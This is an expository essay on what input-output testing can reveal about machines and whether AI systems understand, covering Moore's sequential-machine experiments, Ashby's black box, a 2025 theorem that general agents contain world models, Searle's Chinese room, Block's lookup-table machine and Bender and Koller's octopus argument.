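Newman's objection applies when someone claims that a thing has a certain structure without saying which relation has it. But an experimenter who presses a machine's button and watches its lamp knows what pressing and flashing are, so "the lamp flashes on every third press" is a definite claim that could be false. She can't observe how the machine gets from the press to the flash, because the machine is sealed. Mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly how much testing can reveal about such a system.

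### Machines with finitely many states

Most of these results are about finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a finite number of inner states and of possible inputs and outputs, and it follows two fixed rules. If it is in state q and receives input x, it moves to state next(q, x) and gives output out(q, x). Its past affects its behaviour only through its current state.

Two states are enough for a box with one button and a lamp that flashes on every second press. A press in the first state produces no flash and moves the box to the second state, where the next press produces a flash and moves the box back to the first.

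A box could also do this with four states, numbered 1 to 4, that it cycles through in order, flashing as it leaves 2 and 4. States 1 and 3 differ inside the box, but the lamp will do the same thing from either one, however often someone presses the button. Two states are equivalent when every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are equivalent when every state of each has an equivalent state in the other. The two-state and four-state boxes are equivalent, so no test of this kind can tell them apart.

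### Moore's two boxes

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the basic results in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). "Gedanken-experiments" are thought experiments, and Moore's machines existed only on paper. In his experiments, an experimenter chooses inputs, possibly based on earlier outputs, and records the outputs. She may have several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state, but she must eventually stop.

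Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment of this kind, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. So nobody can identify a completely unknown machine by testing it, however long they test.

Suppose two sealed boxes each have a button and a lamp. Box A has one state and never lights its lamp. Box B counts presses, flashes on the 101st and starts counting again, so it needs 101 states, one for each count from 0 to 100. If Box B starts from zero, a test of 100 presses can't distinguish the boxes, because both stay dark throughout. Testing extra copies doesn't help, because every copy of Box B stays dark for just as long. A 101st press would distinguish these two boxes, but it wouldn't distinguish Box A from a box that first flashes on the 102nd. In general, no experiment can distinguish a machine from one that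 behaves identically until the experiment ends and then does something else.

If the tester already knows that she has either Box A or Box B, 101 presses are enough. More generally, if two machines have n₁ and n₂ states, and their starting states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 inputs will separate them. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Put all the states of both machines into one group. For Boxes A and B, that makes 102 states.
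2. Split the group into states that a single input can tell apart, then split those groups using two inputs, then three, and so on.
3. If allowing one more input splits nothing, allowing further inputs won't either, because each round of splitting depends only on the groups left by the round before.
4. Every successful round adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states. So there are at most 101 successful rounds.

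Moore stated the limit as 2n − 1 for two machines with n states each. (He made the output depend only on the machine's current state, and under that convention Box B needs one more state, for the lit lamp.)

### Where the bound comes from

If the tester knows the size of a box, a run of presses that don't light the lamp is also informative. After 100 presses of a one-button box with at most 100 states, the tester has pressed the button in every state the box can reach, so if the lamp has stayed dark, it will never light.

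But the test can't show that the box has at most 100 states, since Box B would have stayed dark too. The tester has to get this limit from another source, such as the designer or an inspection of the parts. Even then, the limit may be too high to test. Seven two-way switches have 128 possible settings, which is enough to count to 101. Forty switches could delay the flash for about 1.1 trillion presses, or roughly 35,000 years at one press a second.

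After a million presses without light, it is sensible to believe that the lamp doesn't work, but the reason comes from what we know about people who build boxes, hardly any of whom would build Box B, or from a general preference for simple hypotheses. As in Hume's problem of induction, the tester expects the lamp to stay dark because it has so far, but her presses don't prove that it will.

Moore also showed when someone can identify a machine and not merely tell two apart. She needs to know that it has n states, m possible inputs and p possible outputs, that no two of its states are equivalent, and that the right inputs will take it from any state to any other. Then an experiment on a single copy is enough to identify the machine, and its length need not exceed

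n^(nm+2) × pⁿ / n!

With two states, two inputs and two outputs, this comes to 128 inputs. With ten states it is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 90,000 years at a million inputs a second. Many machines need far fewer, but not all do. A lock that opens on a six-digit code needs only about six states to track how much of the code someone has entered, yet finding the code may take about a million key presses.

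The condition that every state can be reached from every other is needed because a box might otherwise permanently leave the states that distinguish it from another box. Suppose a box flashes on its 101st press and then stays dark forever. If a previous owner has already pressed it 101 times, nobody can now distinguish it from Box A.

Testing can also destroy the information it is meant to reveal. Moore described a machine with four states and two inputs in which any two states are distinguishable, but no experiment on a single copy is sure to reveal which state it started in. One input sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, so anyone who begins with that input can never learn which of the two was the starting state. The other input does the same to states 1 and 2. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A second copy of the machine in the same starting state solves the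 problem. This is one advantage of testing software, because people can copy a program and restart it from the same point.

A language model with fixed weights also has a finite number of states, if we count each possible input text as a state. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens, that number has about 470,000 digits, so the bound it gives is too large to use. Anyone who draws a general conclusion from a model's answers therefore relies on another assumption, usually that the model handles similar questions in similar ways.

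### Ashby's black box

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked on the same problem with brains in mind. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used the term "Black Box theory" for the study of systems that people can't fully observe. Ashby hoped it would eventually help doctors restore normal function to patients, whom he described as sick organisms "of fearful complexity".

In Ashby's version, an investigator applies inputs to the box and keeps a dated record of what goes in and what comes out. She can learn about the box only by rearranging this record and looking for regularities in it. *The Black Box*, a set of notes on Ashby's chapter, explains that even a complete study specifies a box only "up to an isomorphism", meaning that it specifies the structure but not which system has that structure.

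Ashby described three machines that look different but behave identically. One is an axle that turns against a spring, with a heavy wheel in a trough of thick liquid. Someone turns a dial at one end and reads a dial at the other. An electrical circuit can respond in the same way, because a coil resists changes in current much as a heavy wheel resists changes in speed. Someone who could use only the dials could not tell the axle from the circuit.

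Equivalence leaves at least two things open. A box may have more states than it needs, like the box that counts to four to flash on every second press. Boxes with the same states may also be built differently. Box B could be a wheel with 101 teeth that moves on by one tooth at each press, or seven switches that count in binary. The two would behave differently if they were damaged, since a wheel that loses a tooth might flash one press early, while a jammed switch could throw the count out by 64. But to find this out, someone has to interfere with the inside of the box.

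How much this matters depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues' Dr Decode, who judged programs by what was inside them, could think that one of two equivalent machines understands falling objects and the other doesn't. On his view, even an endless test of inputs and outputs couldn't settle the question. The philosopher Ned Block based a well-known objection to behavioural tests on this idea. He imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. But if understanding is just an ability, two equivalent machines understand equally well.

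Ashby imagined visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Ashby argued that we say the dog remembers because we can't see the present state of its brain. If we could, we could explain the cringing from that state without mentioning the accident. He concluded that whether a system has "memory" depends partly on how much of it the observer can see. This goes a little too far, since the accident did change something in the dog, whoever is looking. But it is a fair warning about words like "memory" and "model", which observers sometimes use for something they have found inside a system and sometimes for whatever they need to suppose in order to predict it.

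### From black boxes to models

Ashby later tried to show that some systems must contain a model of their surroundings. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem about regulators, which keep something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

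The good regulator theorem seems too weak to show, from a regulator's success alone, that it is a model of the system it regulates. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows only that such a regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. A regulator that took the same action in every state would meet this condition, but hardly anyone would call it a model.

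In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach goals. They showed that if an agent stays in one environment but can pursue many different goals, anyone who can ask it what it would do can work out roughly how the environment behaves from the answers alone. The theorem builds on a result Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024, that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of causes and effects there.

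The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions. Each action leads from a given state to others with fixed probabilities.
- From any state, some series of actions can lead to any other.

Each goal consists of one or more sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several sub-goals in order, and it may have a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

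The agent needs a failure rate of at most δ, which means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.25, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time. The agent must also be deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same situation.

### How the extraction works

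Suppose a robot lives in a building with a stiff door that closes by itself. Each push opens the door with probability 0.3. An observer who can't see the door wants to find that probability by asking the robot what it would do.

The observer gives the robot an either-or goal. It succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most k times in the next ten pushes, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence the door, so it can only bet on the more likely result. The observer asks about k = 0, then k = 1 and so on, and only needs to know which arm the robot would raise each time.

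| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right arm |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. This matches the door's true rate exactly only by luck, because the robot would also switch at k = 3 if the door opened 35% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of up to 0.5 may make any bet that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

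Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability, the estimate is never wrong by more than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the robot makes a first move and then pushes the door and gets a result ten times. The limit on the error is then about 0.14 for a perfect robot and 0.20 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. With 1,000 pushes, the perfect robot's limit falls to about 0.014. As long as the failure rate δ is below 1, longer goals can bring the error as close to zero as the observer wants. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer gets a complete transition model, which lists how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state.

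The limit is less reassuring for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, a robot asked about 100 pushes would bet at the first question that the door would never open in those 100, so the observer's estimate would be zero. The robot's bet would be right about 90% of the time. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without knowing about very rare events, and an observer who relies on its choices won't learn about them either.

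A second theorem in the paper explains why the goals need several steps. If an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its choices put no limits on the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. For example, if two levers are equally likely to release a coin, pulling the left one is a perfect choice whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Similarly, a correct answer to whether orange is closer to red or to blue reveals an order but no distances.

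Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned by taking random actions for between 500 and 10,000 steps. With goals based on up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. It is encouraging that the method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But these agents planned using a model they had built from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. Only the proof supports the claim that agents built without a model must still carry the same information.

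The requirement that agents be deterministic looked like a serious gap, since many real systems make some choices at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that do, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would win half its bets. It would always do at least half as well as the best possible robot, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below the limit, the estimate is somewhat less accurate than for a deterministic agent. With 1,000 pushes at our door and a failure rate of 0.25, the error can be up to about 0.023, compared with 0.017 for a deterministic agent. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a much smaller set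 of goals is enough.

### Whether the agent has the model

The title of the 2025 paper says that general agents *contain* world models, but "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things researchers call world models, and adds that even a plain policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues mean an approximately correct transition model that can be worked out from the agent's policy. They don't require the agent to have inner states that mirror the environment, and they state that they have not proved that the agent uses its model, for planning or anything else, or that it knows anything.

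Suppose every taxi trip costs £3 plus £2 a mile, and a driver has memorised a list of fares between towns. Anyone who knows the formula can work out from the list that two towns with a £13 fare between them are five miles apart. The list contains the distances in the sense that someone can recover them. But the driver may never have thought about miles, and he doesn't need them to charge the right fare.

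An agent could be like that driver. A lookup table that gave the best action for every goal and history would satisfy all the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the same transition model from it. The table would be enormous, and whoever compiled it would probably have needed the probabilities, but nothing in the table itself would correspond to the door.

The observer does all the arithmetic, but the model's information about this particular door must have come from the robot's choices, because Richens and colleagues' procedure has no training and is the same for every agent and environment. It is harder to rule out the observer as the source with probes, because researchers have to train them, and a probe might learn the facts itself. Richens and colleagues also distinguish their result from older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that a sufficiently consistent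 agent behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs and desires. People can sometimes attribute beliefs in this way even to an agent that acts purely at random. The new procedure doesn't apply to such an agent, because it requires more competence, and what it recovers has to be approximately true of the environment.

But the observer does supply the list of states and actions, and the goals described in terms of them. This addresses Newman's objection, because the result is then about specified relations and not just about some relation or other. The theorem therefore assumes an agent that already responds correctly to goals stated in those terms. It also assumes that the agent is competent, which the observer can't establish simply by watching it succeed. To know that its failure rate is at most δ, she has to know how well the best possible agent would do, and that depends on the probabilities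 she wants to recover.

On an ability-based account, an agent's competence across a wide range of goals is already a good part of understanding, so the theorem assumes this kind of understanding and does not prove it. It does show that no agent can have this competence without accurate information about what leads to what. This counts against the idea that a system could do well at a wide range of long tasks through tricks unrelated to the facts.

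A model-based account requires more, because it depends on how the information is organised and whether the system uses it. Even a transition model that the agent uses may not provide an explanation. For example, a fisherman with accurate tide tables can plan every trip for a year without knowing that the Moon affects the tides.

Richens and colleagues point out a similar gap concerning causes. Suppose the reading on a thermometer and the warmth of a room always appear together in the state the agent sees. An agent that knows how often each combination follows each action can plan just as well without knowing which of the two causes the other. It needs that knowledge only if something changes, for example if someone holds a match to the thermometer. The 2024 theorem was about this kind of change, so an agent that can cope with enough such changes must know more than one that can only pursue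 new goals in the same room.

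## Thought experiments about receiving without understanding

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must carry accurate information about its surroundings to succeed at a wide range of goals. But a thermometer also carries accurate information about its surroundings, and nobody thinks it understands heat. To find out what else understanding might require, philosophers and linguists have imagined a locked room, a machine full of stored replies and an octopus that listens in on a cable.

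### From information to belief

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge and belief in terms of information. He took from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication the idea that information is an objective matter of how one event depends on another. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them.

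Dretske's condition for carrying information is strict. As Suppes states it in *Probability and information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F only if

P(s is F | r) = 1,

given what the receiver already knows. So a thermometer that shows 20°C carries the information that the room is at 20°C only if it would never show 20°C at another temperature. Suppes thinks it is a mistake to demand a probability of 1, though not one that ruins Dretske's project. Real instruments are sometimes wrong, so hardly any of them would meet the condition. A lower threshold has a cost too. If ten people pass on a message and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten get it right is only about 60%.

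Even a perfect thermometer has no beliefs, and Dretske thought it lacked two things that belief requires. One is a certain way of coding information. The oil-pressure light on a dashboard, an example from *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, codes information digitally because it is either on or off. It would be analog if its brightness varied with the pressure. In a summary of the book under the same title, Dretske (1983) uses this distinction to explain the difference between seeing a duck and recognising it as a duck. The senses deliver the duck's colour, shape and movement together, in analog form. To recognise it, a person has to extract the single fact that it is a duck and leave out the rest.

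The other thing missing is a history of learning. For Dretske, a belief is an inner structure, presumably in the brain, that has acquired through learning the role of carrying certain information. Suppose a girl learns to recognise ducks, and a brain state comes to guide what she says and does because it occurs when ducks are present. If a wooden decoy later triggers that state, she has a false belief. A thermometer can be wrong only by the standards of the people who use it. Learning might therefore give a system its own standard of correctness, which Eddington's calculator lacked.

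But this explanation of error conflicts with the strict condition. If a decoy would have fooled the girl while she was learning, the state never guaranteed that a duck was present. It guaranteed at most that there was a duck or a decoy, so responding to a decoy is not an error. Dretske could say that there were no decoys around then, but in that case what she believes depends on what happened to be in the pond.

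Training also gives a language model's inner states new roles, so Dretske's account doesn't obviously exclude language models. It is less clear what those states carry information about. The sentence "the bridge is closed" carries information about the bridge only if people don't write it when the bridge is open. By Dretske's standard, a model trained on unreliable text gets information about what people write, but it gets information about the world only where the writers could not have been wrong.

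### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story didn't include that detail.

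Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He identifies the Chinese symbols by shape and follows the rules to choose which ones to send out in response to others. He doesn't know that the first batch contains background information about restaurants, the second a story and the third questions about it. With good enough rules, his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands.

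We can set out his argument like this:

1. To run a program is to manipulate symbols by their shapes according to rules.
2. Searle could run any program for answering questions in Chinese by following its rules himself.
3. He would still understand no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.
5. Human brains produce understanding through their causal powers.
6. So a machine that understood would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and a program alone can't provide them.

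The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also covers Searle's later version, which starts from three axioms: programs have only syntax (rules about the form of symbols), minds have semantics (meaning), and syntax is not enough for semantics.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he thought brains were machines. He also thought Martians with a different chemistry might understand things. He compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll, which only experiments can settle.

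### Three replies

Many critics object to the step from 3 to 4. Searle's ignorance shows that whoever carries out the program need not understand Chinese, but perhaps something else does. According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols understands Chinese.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no system within him does. But suppose a clerk memorises a chess program written entirely in numbers and carries it out without knowing that the numbers stand for chess moves. He will beat good players, though he couldn't say how a bishop moves. The ability to play well belongs to the procedure, and he is unaware of that ability. The clerk shows that we can't always learn what a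 procedure can do by asking the person who carries it out, though he doesn't show that the procedure understands chess.

Searle also objects that the systems reply would imply that his stomach thinks, since someone could describe digestion as a program and food as its input. Newman's objection helps answer this, because it shows that anyone who may choose the interpretation afterwards can find almost any structure in a stomach. In the room, the Chinese language fixed the interpretation in advance, and answers to new questions still make sense under it. Searle can still say that Chinese speakers outside the room supply that interpretation. So the systems reply reveals a gap in his argument, but he is right that it gives no independent reason to think the system understands.

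In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols.

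Searle is right about the concession, but someone can give up strong AI and still think that the robot understands. He again infers what the robot lacks from what he himself lacks, but the inference is weaker here. When a hamburger was in front of the camera, the robot would enter a state that led its arm to pick the hamburger up. If the robot acquired that state by learning, Dretske might well count it as a belief about hamburgers.

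Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have made Searle's argument obsolete. A model gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree", and a model that takes in images can also connect the word "apple" with the sight of an apple. This is a fair answer to the claim that programs have no semantics at all. But a man in a room could do the arithmetic on those positions, and on the numbers that make up the image, without knowing that any of it concerned apples. So someone who accepted Searle's answer to the robot reply has no reason to change her mind. The essay is also wrong to say that Searle's 1980 paper does not mention consciousness. Searle allows there that other chemical processes might produce consciousness, although his main argument doesn't rely on that point.

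In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because they reproduce only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce understanding.

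Whether copying a pattern is enough to produce understanding depends on what sort of thing understanding is. If it is like the sugar a leaf makes, a copy is not enough, because a computer model of a leaf makes no sugar. If it is an ability, as some philosophers think, it is more like addition, which a computer model of a pocket calculator really does perform. Searle needs understanding to be like sugar, but he doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that affected their neighbours in exactly the same way, she would go on speaking Chinese and saying that she understood it. Searle could hold that her understanding had gone, since he doesn't accept behaviour as a test, but it would be hard to say when she lost it or what caused the loss.

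The water pipes may also seem absurd mainly because of their size. William Lycan raised this objection against a similar example by Ned Block, in which an army of people controls a robot. Lycan said that someone who shrank to the size of a molecule inside a living brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and would find it just as absurd that they could amount to an experience. Block agreed that this changes people's intuitions, but replied with a version in which one small person does the whole job, so the absurdity can't be attributed to the number of people.

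When he considers all three replies together, Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He treats the program as a reason to withdraw that judgement, just as we might stop assuming that a man weeping at a funeral was grieving if we learned he was a professional mourner. But neurons presumably account for everything that people do, and we don't take that as a reason to deny that people have minds. Discovering a program is a reason to withdraw the judgement only if we already have reason to think that programs can't produce understanding.

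### Rulebooks and trained networks

A recent preprint in the PhilSci Archive examines why the Chinese room is so persuasive. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, contrasts it with the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between one life and five. The trolley problem would be just as hard with a self-driving car. The Chinese room, by contrast, gets much of its force from the picture of a man turning the pages of a rulebook, which depends on two features of the AI of 1980:

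- The rules are static. A designer wrote them in advance, and they relate symbols only as the book specifies, so the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have nothing in common.
- The workings are hidden from the system itself. The man can't tell whether he is dealing with a question about emotions or one about geography.

Kim argues that neither feature fits current language models well. These models learn their own representations, in which related words have related positions. In some experiments, their reports about their inner states have depended on those states.

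In the preprint, Kim proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system understands with three separate questions, about how well its states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. Kim does not claim to refute Searle or to show that language models understand anything, and allows that the formal argument may hold without the picture. Kim also allows that a system can track the structure of the world without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature.

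Kim is probably right about the picture. A small language model with a billion weights needs about two billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A man doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would take about 63 years to produce the first token. People imagine the Chinese room as something far simpler than this, which may be why they are confident that nothing in it understands.

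Searle could answer that working for 63 years wouldn't teach the man Chinese either. He said his argument applied to any program, and a trained model's weights can be printed in a book like any other rules. The weights are usually just as fixed, because training stops before people use the model. Kim also assumes that Searle's rulebook captures almost none of the world's structure. That is hard to believe, because the book lets someone answer any question about a story as well as a native speaker. If the book does capture a lot of structure, the picture of the Chinese room was always misleading, and the room is less different from a trained network than Kim suggests.

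### Block's machine

Searle's argument is about every program. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block makes a narrower argument, using a machine that nobody would be tempted to call intelligent once they knew how it worked. He attacks the principle that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent, meaning able to think or reason at all, not clever.

Block imagines every conversation that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because a typist can produce only finitely many strings of letters in that time. A huge team of programmers keeps the conversations in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps choosing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores these conversations. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random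 and types its next line. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

Block's machine can hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers thought of every joke it makes. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

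Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system, but he doesn't require the system to work like a human brain. He thinks it would be crude prejudice to call Martians unintelligent just because they think by quite different processes. He also disagrees with Searle, because he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even if a little man inside does the manipulating. For Block, much depends on whether the system's states affect one another as our mental states do.

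### The size of the table

Even a short conversation would need an impossibly large table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible exchanges of 100 words is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store a trillion entries, the universe would hold about 10⁹² entries, and the table would still be 10³⁰⁸ times too big. People can speak 100 words in less than a minute. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations in an hour of typing.

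Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ exchanges are nonsense. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a single reply to each thing the person might say. If the person contributes half the words, this reduces the table from 10⁴⁰⁰ entries to about 10²⁰⁰. Both reductions together would leave about 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. But people can talk nonsense to the machine, so the table can't leave out nonsense from their half of the conversation. Doubling the length to 200 words also squares the number of entries.

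A physical system that can converse sensibly about whatever people raise can't rely on a stored reply for each conversation. It has to reuse the same parts for different conversations. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about as much storage as three billion 100-word exchanges. That is enough to memorise many common conversations, but only a negligible share of the possible ones.

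This helps a tester only if her questions are hard to foresee, because a table for a fixed exam of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 entries. Many possible systems also lie between a lookup table and a system that understands. Block suggests a hybrid with a fairly small table and some tricks like those of ELIZA. That program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, picked out words such as "father" and replied with a suitable stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

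Block thinks the size of the table does not affect his argument. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely conceivable machine can be a counterexample to such a claim. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the claim to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also found the condition ambiguous, since some version of his machine might meet it if the search only has to stay manageable for long enough, and people might not meet it if the search has to avoid exponential growth altogether.

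Block's argument therefore works against the view that performance is all there is to understanding. Chen and colleagues' Dr Benchmark, who thought performance at least partly constitutes understanding, would face this objection if he went that far. The argument is much less of a problem for someone who treats conversation only as evidence of understanding. Moore's results on sealed boxes had already shown that no finite test can rule out every possible mechanism, but a tester can rule out Block's because she knows the universe is too small to contain it.

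### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use a different thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

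In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very well. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

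O can make small talk without being caught. When A describes a coconut catapult that she has invented and asks for suggestions, O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. When a bear later chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, O can't help her. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same request.

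*To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and that its claim has sometimes confused people. Readers can easily confuse the prediction that a receiver trained only on form will eventually reveal that it doesn't grasp meaning with the claim that it wouldn't grasp meaning however well it performed.

GPT-2's failure supports the prediction only weakly, because GPT-2 was a poor model by later standards. A current model's success wouldn't clearly refute it either, because many current models have learned from images and human feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller base the prediction on the argument that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That rules out a lookup table, but not a receiver that has worked out from the messages how ropes, weights and sticks depend on one another.

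The argument for the second claim is that meaning relates forms to something else, and the training text contains only forms. This is not enough to establish the claim. Astronomers can work out what stars are made of, although only starlight reaches their instruments, because a star's composition affects its light. Bender and Koller agree that people's intents affect what they write, and that a model learns "some reflection" of meaning. But astronomers can compare starlight with the light of hydrogen in a laboratory, while O has no coconuts to compare with the word "coconut".

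Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. They argue that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what the programs do when they run. Critics replied that public collections of code include tests that specify which output a program should give for which input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

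### Two receivers

Eddington described the mind as a receiving station that gets only dots and dashes from the nerves, much as O, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, gets them from a cable. If receiving only signals made it impossible to learn what they are about, people couldn't learn it either. Bender and Koller believe that people can, so they need to explain how people differ from O.

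We can't distinguish people from O by saying that people know what their signals are connected with. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Dretske's account of introspection explain that a woman can see her weight by looking at a bathroom scale only if she takes for granted some connection between the scale and herself. O has no such belief about a connection between the clicks and coconuts. But a newborn baby presumably has no beliefs about the signals in her optic nerve either, and she still learns to recognise her mother.

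The two receivers also lack different things. Eddington thought the mind could never learn the intrinsic nature of a table, but someone without that knowledge can still find the table when another person mentions it. Bender and Koller say O could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. To do so, he would have to connect the word with another kind of signal, the look or feel of a coconut. People receive both kinds, but O's cable carries only words.

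Action is one way to make such connections. When a baby pushes a cup off a table, the signals she receives depend on the signals her brain sent to her arm, so she can find out what causes what. She also has something at stake, since she goes hungry if she mistakes a toy for food. O only listens until he cuts the cable. After that he can test his guesses on A, but he gets only words back. A language model with tools is somewhere between the baby and O, because it can run a program it has written and see whether the program works.

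Searle would say that action only adds more symbols. The same is true of Eddington's receiver, which Eddington thought could still learn the structure of the world. But action doesn't seem necessary for meaning. A woman paralysed from birth who could see and hear would presumably know what "cup" means.

Bender and Koller emphasise shared perception most. They cite studies in which toddlers learned the name of an object from an adult who was looking at it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. The child uses the adult's attention to work out which of the many things she can see goes with the word. Similarly, Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it.

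This is a real difference between a child and O, but O may need only a little of what the child has. In Newman's ring of four acquaintances, there were eight ways to pair the people with dots on a circle. Once someone learns which dot is A, only two are left, and learning which dot is B leaves one. A receiver that has learned the structure of a language may also need only a few connections to the world to fix many others. If the structure is irregular enough, the receiver may need none. Researchers matched most of GPT-4's colours to people's using only the similarities between colours. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so the result doesn't show what O could do. But it counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a system with a large collection of text and a separate collection of photographs would have no way to connect the two. O might also match some of A's words to things he knows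 under the sea, such as "rope" to long strands of kelp.

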